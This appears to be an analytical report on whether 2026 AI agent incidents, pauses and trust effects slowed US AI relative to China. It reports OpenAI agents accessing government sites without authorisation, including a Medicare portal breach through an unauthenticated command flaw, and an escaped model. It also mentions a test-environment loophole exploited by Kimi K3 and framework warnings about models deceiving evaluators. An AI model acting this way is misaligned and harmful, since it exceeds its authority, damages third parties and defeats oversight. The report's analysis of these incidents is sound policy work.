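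Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer. They had used keys found online to get data from the Census Bureau, and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. An agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June. The evaluator Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into an Education Department website, but OpenAI did not confirm this. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

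### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The incidents led to these slowdowns, some of which had other causes as well:

- In late July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted form of this work fairly quickly and then cleared the other projects one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
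- On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, its next flagship model. Smaller training runs and tests continued.
- Anthropic paused some of its training environments after its own incidents. It had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by the beginning of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
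- In late September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The model that had escaped did not resume, and OpenAI planned to train a replacement from a fresh start.
- On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

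OpenAI's August measures had a second cause. On 7 August the company had determined that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its own risk framework, which would have called for stricter security even without the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a briefing in which OpenAI stressed that it was not simply reacting to the attack. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, so the attack may account for less than the full two weeks lost.

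The September pause lasted between six and 11 days, depending on when it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision a few hours after the disclosures of 25 September, while OpenAI's later statement suggests that training stopped soon after the escape on the 20th. Including the two weeks in the summer, OpenAI stopped training its best models for 20 to 25 days. Parrack's estimate of weeks to months is higher because he also counts failed training runs and the cancelled release.

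The new safeguards also use computing power, and will continue to do so after training resumes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the model uses. If the company monitored everything it runs, with a fixed supply of chips, it would have 83 per cent of its computing power left for other work. On IFP's scale, where each halving of computing power removes 3.25 months of the lead it gives, that reduction would remove about 26 days. The actual loss must be smaller, since OpenAI monitors only some of its work, but it could still be a fair fraction of the time lost to the pauses.

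The restriction on internet access probably sets OpenAI back less. OpenAI trains its frontier models on a saved copy of part of the web, built before the escape of 20 September, where they can still practise browsing and using applications. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company had kept a few connections open after July for purposes such as logging. When it had its own agents attack the services on these connections, they found weaknesses in almost every one.

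The companies stopped to find out what had gone wrong, not because of a new law or lost customers. This is the least political way an incident can slow a country down. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. The premise that an incident slows the country where it happens therefore held for one company, and for some weeks for two, but the setback was small.

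### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced a longer delay than any of these, postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. In an essay published the same day, Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused the decision. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his reason: "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety."

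This delay shouldn't be counted as time lost to the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was part of Amodei's case for slowing down in September, but he had other reasons, above all the prospect of AI systems that build their own successors, and those would have remained without the incidents. The delay is about twice as long as OpenAI's two training pauses combined, so including it would roughly triple the total.

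The delay is also only partial. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The United States would lose that much only if Anthropic's American competitors paused too, and that day OpenAI's leaders did not promise to pause. They proposed a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which would be raised in steps as safety methods improve.

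A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But the estimate also suggests that the August pauses had done little to slow Anthropic over the year as a whole.

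### The response in Washington and the states

CNAS feared that alarmed legislators would write restrictive rules after an incident. In 2026 they mostly asked questions instead, and the Senate opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. But that inquiry is poor evidence of a backlash, because it had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

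The main state laws on frontier AI also predate the summer 2026 incidents, so they could not have been a reaction to them. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Both laws give officials rules to enforce the next time an agent escapes.

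The federal government had intervened more forcefully earlier in the year because of what the new models could do. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the host says that President Trump took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline, and quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, describing a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. In June, a month before the attack, the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A government can evidently slow its own companies down without an accident. The effect of the later incidents is also harder to isolate because American companies were releasing models under political supervision before the escaped agents became known.

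After the incidents, the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the companies, but at the end of November Amodei was still asking Congress for a binding law. He wants companies to assess each model's risks before training it, and he wants an agency that could ban the release of dangerous models. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. After criticism, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now opposes any broad override of state laws.

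One of Amodei's proposals would slow American AI more than the pauses did. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more powerful new model to help build the next one, and a regulator could extend that period. Companies could still work with their older models and human researchers, so development would continue, but the rule would apply to every American developer and every big advance. If Congress passed such a law because of the incidents, the incidents would have caused a national setback for the first time.

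Legal pressure has also discouraged companies from slowing down. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law commonly targets agreements between competitors to produce less or more slowly. A company that wants to slow down after an incident may therefore find it legally safer to do so alone, although this also puts it at the greatest disadvantage.

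It is too early to rule out a backlash, since American opinion took years to turn decisively against nuclear power after Three Mile Island. But four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents had led to investigations, promises and proposals, and little that forced American laboratories to train more slowly.

### Chinese models before and after July

Chinese models looked unusually close to American ones just before the attack became public. In June the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2, which seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at multi-step agent tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. Within hours it became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. scaling01 reports that, on 35 tests Moonshot chose itself, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's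 Claude Fable 5 on 12.

More careful measures put the gap at roughly four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023. For the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. That lag corresponds to 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, to be about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency may have a political agenda, and notes that CAISI found a widening gap while the independent firm Artificial Analysis found a fairly steady one.

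Artificial Analysis's "Intelligence Index", which combines many tests, gives a rough picture of what happened next. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released stronger models. OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their work during those weeks. The figures come from an Associated Press article on ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), whose headline nevertheless described China as closing the gap.

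By late November the gap on this index was 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of the gap is due to tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. Because of this change, the November scores can't be compared directly with those of July.

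Estimates in months moved much less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also gives six to seven months in December, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half. These estimates almost exactly match Epoch's long-run average. They would be a clear widening from the four months that Epoch found for open-weight models in the first part of the year, but a comparison of two particular models depends a good deal on when each company released its own.

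Bloomberg Intelligence found the opposite trend. Its report of 5 October, described in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, put the gap at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May. The change followed the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 81.1 on the LiveBench tests, compared with 83.4 for an Anthropic model. That small difference can still represent months of work, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst responsible, credited China's growing expertise and its skill at getting more out of domestic hardware, and did not mention American pauses.

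These figures do not show that the incidents helped China gain on the United States. Qian thinks Epoch's index shows that China is "nowhere close to catching up" in general capability, whatever people in Washington believe. I would put less weight on a single index than Qian does, but most measurements made after July show an American lead as large as before or larger.

### Why a lost month would not show

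The pauses could have reduced the United States' lead without anyone noticing. If every American company had lost the 20 to 25 days that OpenAI lost, and no Chinese company had lost any, a lead of 6.5 months would have fallen to about 5.7 or 5.8 months. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap in cybersecurity at between four and seven months, a range too wide to reveal a change of that size.

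Other factors also affected the American lead during this period. American restrictions on rented chips and new defences against distillation held Chinese companies back in the autumn, for reasons unrelated to escaped agents. According to Tom's Hardware, further curbs on distillation could stretch the gap to nine months. American research was also speeding up as AI did more of it. The lead might have grown by another three weeks if no agent had ever left its test environment, but this can't be tested without a comparable United States that had no incidents.

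Companies had probably done most of the training for the models they released in August and early September before they paused anything. Any slowdown from the summer's delays would therefore appear in later models, so the November ranking is a better test than the September one. The effect of Anthropic's postponed pretraining won't be visible until some time in 2027.

Comparing American companies with each other avoids some of these problems, since they faced the same government and the same market. OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, and gave up a release. Anthropic's best model was already ahead of OpenAI's on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and was ahead again in late November. OpenAI may have lost ground in between, but no Chinese company overtook it.

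The incidents were mild compared with anything CNAS had in mind. As far as anyone has reported, nobody died, no hospital or power grid stopped working, and the agents took limited private data. The incidents are therefore decent evidence that a country can keep its lead through a series of near misses, but they provide almost no evidence about an accident with thousands of victims, after which a company might not get to decide when its training resumes.

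Repeated near misses could still reduce the American lead, even if no single incident were serious enough for Congress to pass a law. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It had stopped training its best models for 20 to 25 of the 72 days between its disclosure on 21 July and its restart on 1 October. At that rate, a company would lose between three and four months a year. If all the leading American laboratories lost that much time while Chinese ones continued at full speed, half of the present lead would be gone within a year.

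## Trust among users, customers and allies

Near misses that set OpenAI's training back by a few weeks could harm American AI more in other ways, even if its laboratories are working at full speed. After an incident, people and firms at home may use less AI, foreign customers may switch suppliers, allied governments may pay for models of their own, and investors may put their money elsewhere.

A loss of trust in one AI company weakens its country's position only if buyers go without AI for a while or switch to a developer from another country. If a bank in Toronto drops OpenAI for Anthropic, it is still buying from an American company. Even a switch to another country's developer may not help the main rival. If a bank in Paris moves from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, the American position weakens, but China gains little.

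### Whether trust decides who benefits

*America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026), written for the Washington think tank Stimson Center, argues that a country gains more from getting AI into its factories, hospitals and public services than from having slightly better models. Adoption depends on trust, because people avoid or oppose a technology they think is risky or unfair. In a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

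Klaassen and McDonald attribute this gap partly to people's experience of technology. Digital payments, transport and health care improved daily life in China within two decades, while many people in the West associate new technology with stagnant wages, online gambling and gig work. They conclude that independent testing and protection for workers would speed up adoption in a democracy.

An American incident could set the country back in the AI race even without a new law if it made people less willing to use AI. Nurses might ignore a diagnostic tool, a union might fight a scheduling system, and a cautious board might put off a purchase for a year.

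But trust can't be the whole explanation. Klaassen and McDonald also cite United Nations polling in which trust in AI is highest in low-income countries, and those countries are not ahead in using it. They also cite an MIT report that 95 per cent of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Distrust doesn't explain that result either, because those firms had already adopted AI. Klaassen and McDonald note that ways of automating factories are better established than ways of automating the office work where Western firms mostly use AI.

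The gap in trust also predates the incidents of 2026. The CNAS argument depends on whether American trust then fell further and whether people used AI less as a result.

### Polls before and after July 2026

Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026 the figure was 55 per cent of 1,397 adults (HotHardware, *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*), with a margin of error of 3.3 points (eMarketer, *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI*, 2026). In the poll published on 30 September, it was 53 per cent (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before OpenAI's disclosure and had hardly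 changed two months after it.

Polls on the pace of AI fit this pattern. In February, 63 per cent of adults said AI was advancing "too quickly", according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In October, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that a poll by The Economist and YouGov put the figure at 71 per cent in May. The choice of pollster therefore affected the results more than the events of the summer did.

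In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of 1,277 adults surveyed online thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, a difference of up to nearly four points could be chance. AI companies themselves also called for a slowdown in September, and 69 per cent of respondents had followed news of those calls, so even a real rise might have little to do with escaped agents.

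People can think badly of AI and still use more of it. In a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40 per cent expected AI to harm society and 49 per cent used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Only a third had used them in 2024. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share using AI for research rose from 37 per cent in 2025 to more than half in March 2026, while the share expecting harm also rose.

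One reason is that people judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on themselves. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. Another reason is that employers choose much of the software their staff use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never used AI at work fell from 58 to 45 per cent between April and November 2025.

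These usage figures predate July. They show that rising distrust needn't reduce use, but a chatbot user who had read about the Hugging Face attack might still hesitate to give an agent access to their company's accounts. Using agents this way is newer and riskier than using a chatbot, and surveys about chatbots hardly measure it.

Distrust seems more likely to affect votes than purchases. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. A government that wanted to slow its laboratories after an accident would have public support, even if people kept using the laboratories' products.

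### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

Australia's experience shows how a foreign government can react when an American company's AI breaks into its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found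 no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. It emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. By then officials were worried that OpenAI would announce it before they did, and Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

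Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public a few days later, complaining that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's visits to three other government sites as entirely normal. His account was too reassuring, because OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

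At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he apologised and promised to notify victims in future even if OpenAI didn't fully understand what had happened. The week before the hearing, the company had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same committee that it had searched its records for Australian government cases and found none.

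The Australian government set up a taskforce and began considering a duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome such a duty. The government also planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards and data centres by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Australia's ABC. An assistant minister said the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, so a bill would probably have come anyway, though with weaker penalties or reporting rules. Government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law.

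None of these measures takes business away from OpenAI. The closest to a procurement change was a minister's request to move the portal's data to a better-protected government website, which fixes an Australian weakness but does not affect the choice of AI supplier.

This makes sense, because Australia was a victim of the agent and not a customer let down by a product. The agent would have reached the portal whatever software Services Australia had bought, and switching to Chinese models wouldn't keep American agents out. Reporting rules and better website security would help more. The reporting rules would presumably also apply to Chinese developers that sell in Australia, so they wouldn't favour China.

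### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

American and foreign customers lost access to Anthropic's best models in June after an order from the American government. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

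The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique demonstrated and wrote that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, but if its account is right, the jailbreak had harmed nobody and all the damage to customers came from the government's response.

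MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

European governments saw the order as a warning about dependence. The European Commission did not want such measures to discriminate against partners, and called for more technological independence. At the G7 summit in Évian, leaders discussed a "trusted partner" arrangement to bypass the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

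The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with large joint investments in models and chips. That would take business from American companies, but only after years of building. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access by contract, backed by credible threats over trade. His plan would tie Europe more closely to American companies. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and the power to run them.

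Companies reacted much less than governments did. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* describes businesses that still put performance and speed ahead of independence. Its examples are weak evidence, since the deals it mentions between Google Cloud and the European companies Thales and Telefónica date from May, before the order. Customers could also wait out the suspension, because it lasted only 19 days and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. A year-long cut-off, or one that covered every American model, would give European firms much more reason to pay the cost of switching.

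### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face, an American company, made the best-known switch to a Chinese model after an incident. When it investigated the July attack, it wanted to use AI to examine a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried frontier models that other companies run and sell access to. The staff had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

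Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from China's Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face's account doesn't name the providers that refused or give their nationality, but Fortune (2026) reports that the model that refused came from one of the leading American AI companies.

Hugging Face made this decision because it needed a capable model that it could run itself, without the safety restrictions of hosted models, and not because it distrusted American AI. It decided before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and it wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. An American open-weight model of the same quality would have worked just as well, and a hosted model with special access for verified security teams might have too.

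But the episode suggests how responses to incidents could help China. Fable 5 could return only with stronger cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic had already admitted that many users found the existing ones too broad. If each incident leads American companies to refuse more requests, more legitimate users will look for a model that doesn't refuse, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

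### Chinese open models abroad

Chinese developers had already gained users before the incidents. *China has subverted the AI race*, a column for The Spectator (Cain, 2026), cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the platform in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 per cent. Singapore's government built the latest version of its model for Southeast Asia on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb's customer-service agent also uses Qwen, alongside 12 other models, and the company's chief executive said this was because Qwen was good, fast and cheap.

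Downloads are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the same model many times. The figures also leave out closed models, so they don't count a company that pays OpenAI for millions of answers a day. Most of the leading American companies earn their money from closed models, while a free download brings Alibaba no direct revenue. China's 41 per cent means it leads in open models, but its share of the whole market may be small.

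This is the only measurable shift towards a rival among the changes in customer behaviour considered here, and price and quality are enough to explain it. Showing that the escaped agents added to it would require evidence that downloads or sales of Chinese models rose faster after July than before, especially in countries such as Australia where the agents had caused trouble.

Singapore's choice also suggests that allies may adapt existing models instead of building their own. Adapting an open model is far cheaper than training one from nothing, so a government that wanted independence from Washington after the Fable 5 order might start from a Chinese model. It would then depend on a Chinese company to keep publishing new versions. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned Europeans not to count on commercial companies to do that.

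### What investors would have to pay for

A loss of trust after an incident could slow research if investors withdraw, because frontier laboratories need outside money for chips. Investors might fear that customers will leave, or that safety work will divert money and computing power from improving products. So far, the evidence on customers gives them little reason to worry.

The direct cost of investigating the incidents is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI told the Australian public that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing past agent activity and using about 7,000 processors to do it. At that rate, a full year would cost about $180 million, less than 1 per cent of even the lower figure that Alexander gave for training GPT-6. A more lasting effect is that OpenAI uses more of its computing power for alignment, the work of making models do what people intend.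 Kwon told the hearing that alignment's share had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage".

An investor who lost faith in OpenAI could move to another American company, which would barely change the US position in the AI race. Moving the money to China would be harder, because US rules have restricted investment in Chinese AI developers since January 2025.

A loss of confidence in AI as a whole would be more serious. It would probably hurt the United States more than China, even if it scared investors in both countries, because the American lead depends heavily on private spending on computing power. The lead would shrink gradually, though, since chips already in data centres would keep running while companies put off buying new ones.

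## Whether the rival is slowed too

An accident at an American company also slows Chinese AI if people in China conclude that their own systems could fail in the same way, or if the damage reaches China. It can also make Chinese companies move faster if they see the American halt as a chance to catch up. CNAS's third premise, that an incident slows the country where it happens more than it slows rivals, depends on which of these effects is strongest.

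### Damage that crosses the border

A faulty product mostly hurts the countries that use it. China largely escaped the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 because few Chinese companies had bought CrowdStrike's software. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a failure in ChatGPT or Claude would also do little direct harm there.

Software that spreads by itself is much harder to contain. In 2017 Russia released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine, and it also disrupted companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. An AI agent that breaks into any computer it can reach would behave more like NotPetya than like CrowdStrike's update.

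But damage in China needn't slow Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that some security specialists want both governments to prepare for an AI-triggered cyberattack that the victim mistakes for a deliberate one. China has already voiced concern that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos as a weapon against it. A government that believed it was under attack would probably want better AI sooner, so the accident could harm both countries but slow AI development in only one.

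### How China answered the American warnings

The best-known Chinese reaction, the remark about "fearmongering", was a response to Amodei's essay rather than to an incident. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, made it on 14 September in reply to a question. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, a Reuters report by Hall, Pan and Baptista, describes Chinese researchers and state media arguing that a slowdown at the frontier would help American companies keep their lead. In July, before the essay, Chinese commentators were already attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

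In his essay, Amodei asked for continued limits on chip sales to China and described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, so Chinese officials had good reason to doubt that safety was his only purpose. The logs of the Hugging Face attack are much better evidence of danger than his essay, because they record what the agents did, regardless of who benefits from the story.

Three days after Guo's remark, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, gave a different reason for carrying on. In The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he suggested that American developers may perceive risks that Chinese developers can't, because the Americans have far more computing power. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they feel those risks too, though he also wanted a balance between development and safety.

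Xu has a commercial interest in this advice, since Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the hardware used to train advanced models. But he also said that day that Huawei couldn't make enough to meet domestic demand. Chinese laboratories may therefore have too few chips to exploit a rival's halt, just as Airbus lacked the capacity to do so after the 737 MAX crashes.

If Xu is right that Chinese models are still too weak to cause this kind of trouble, China may suffer the same setback later. Suppose American companies lose a month in July because their agents keep escaping. Chinese companies, 6.5 months behind, run into the same problem early the next year and lose a month too. The American lead drops to 5.5 months after the first halt and returns to 6.5 after the second. The Chinese halt might well be shorter, because OpenAI has published much about how its agents got out, and Chinese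 companies can learn from that as Boeing learned from the British findings on metal fatigue.

The problem seems to have already reached China. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that DeepSeek's founder co-wrote a paper describing agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". In June, Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of the year. ChinaTalk asks whether the Communist Party would then panic as the White House did, and cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Such limits would deprive China of foreign users but would not restrict its research.

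Pressure from the Chinese public seems weak. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed in September that nobody in China talks about AI ending the world, according to 凤凰网's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026). Huang is not neutral, since he sells AI chips and opposes new safety laws, but his claim is consistent with the high trust in AI that Edelman found in China. State media can report an American accident freely because it wouldn't embarrass the Chinese government, but Chinese readers may still blame the accident on American carelessness.

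### New rules and new safety reports

On the day of Guo's remark, China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee wrote it under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). The framework warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. Several of these warnings would fit the American incidents of that summer. The framework also describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether this could escape human control, a concern close to Amodei's.

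A new version of the framework was due even without the Hugging Face incident, because China had published earlier ones in September 2024 and September 2025. The committee may still have added or sharpened some passages after July. The framework is guidance, and SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, notes that it creates no mandatory duties tied to what a model can do, and that China's binding rules mostly cover applications and their effects on users. China is drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, and officials have announced a law covering AI from development to use. Either could slow companies more than the framework.

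Chinese companies have started publishing more about safety, from a very low base. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) says that developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm looked at releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and searched for specific test results that it could match to a particular model. It found them for 31 releases. It didn't count general statements that a company had tested its model.

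This method makes the companies look worse than a count of their main models would. Arab48 explains that SemiAnalysis treated different sizes and versions of a model as separate releases and didn't credit each one with results published for the main version. The total includes 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies and warned that a missing result doesn't prove that no test was run.

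In the same study, only nine releases, or 1.1 per cent, had published safety test results at or before launch. A company that publishes its results months later may have tested before launch, but outsiders have no evidence that the testing delayed the release.

Thorbecke lists what has changed since:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. It was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks.
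- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

These steps are evidence that Chinese developers think at least some of the danger applies to their own systems. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected something like this when China set up its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, arguing that ideas about AI safety could spread between political systems without a treaty. Chinese laboratories also have evidence from within China, where researchers at a Shanghai safety laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found early, measurable components of a loss of human control.

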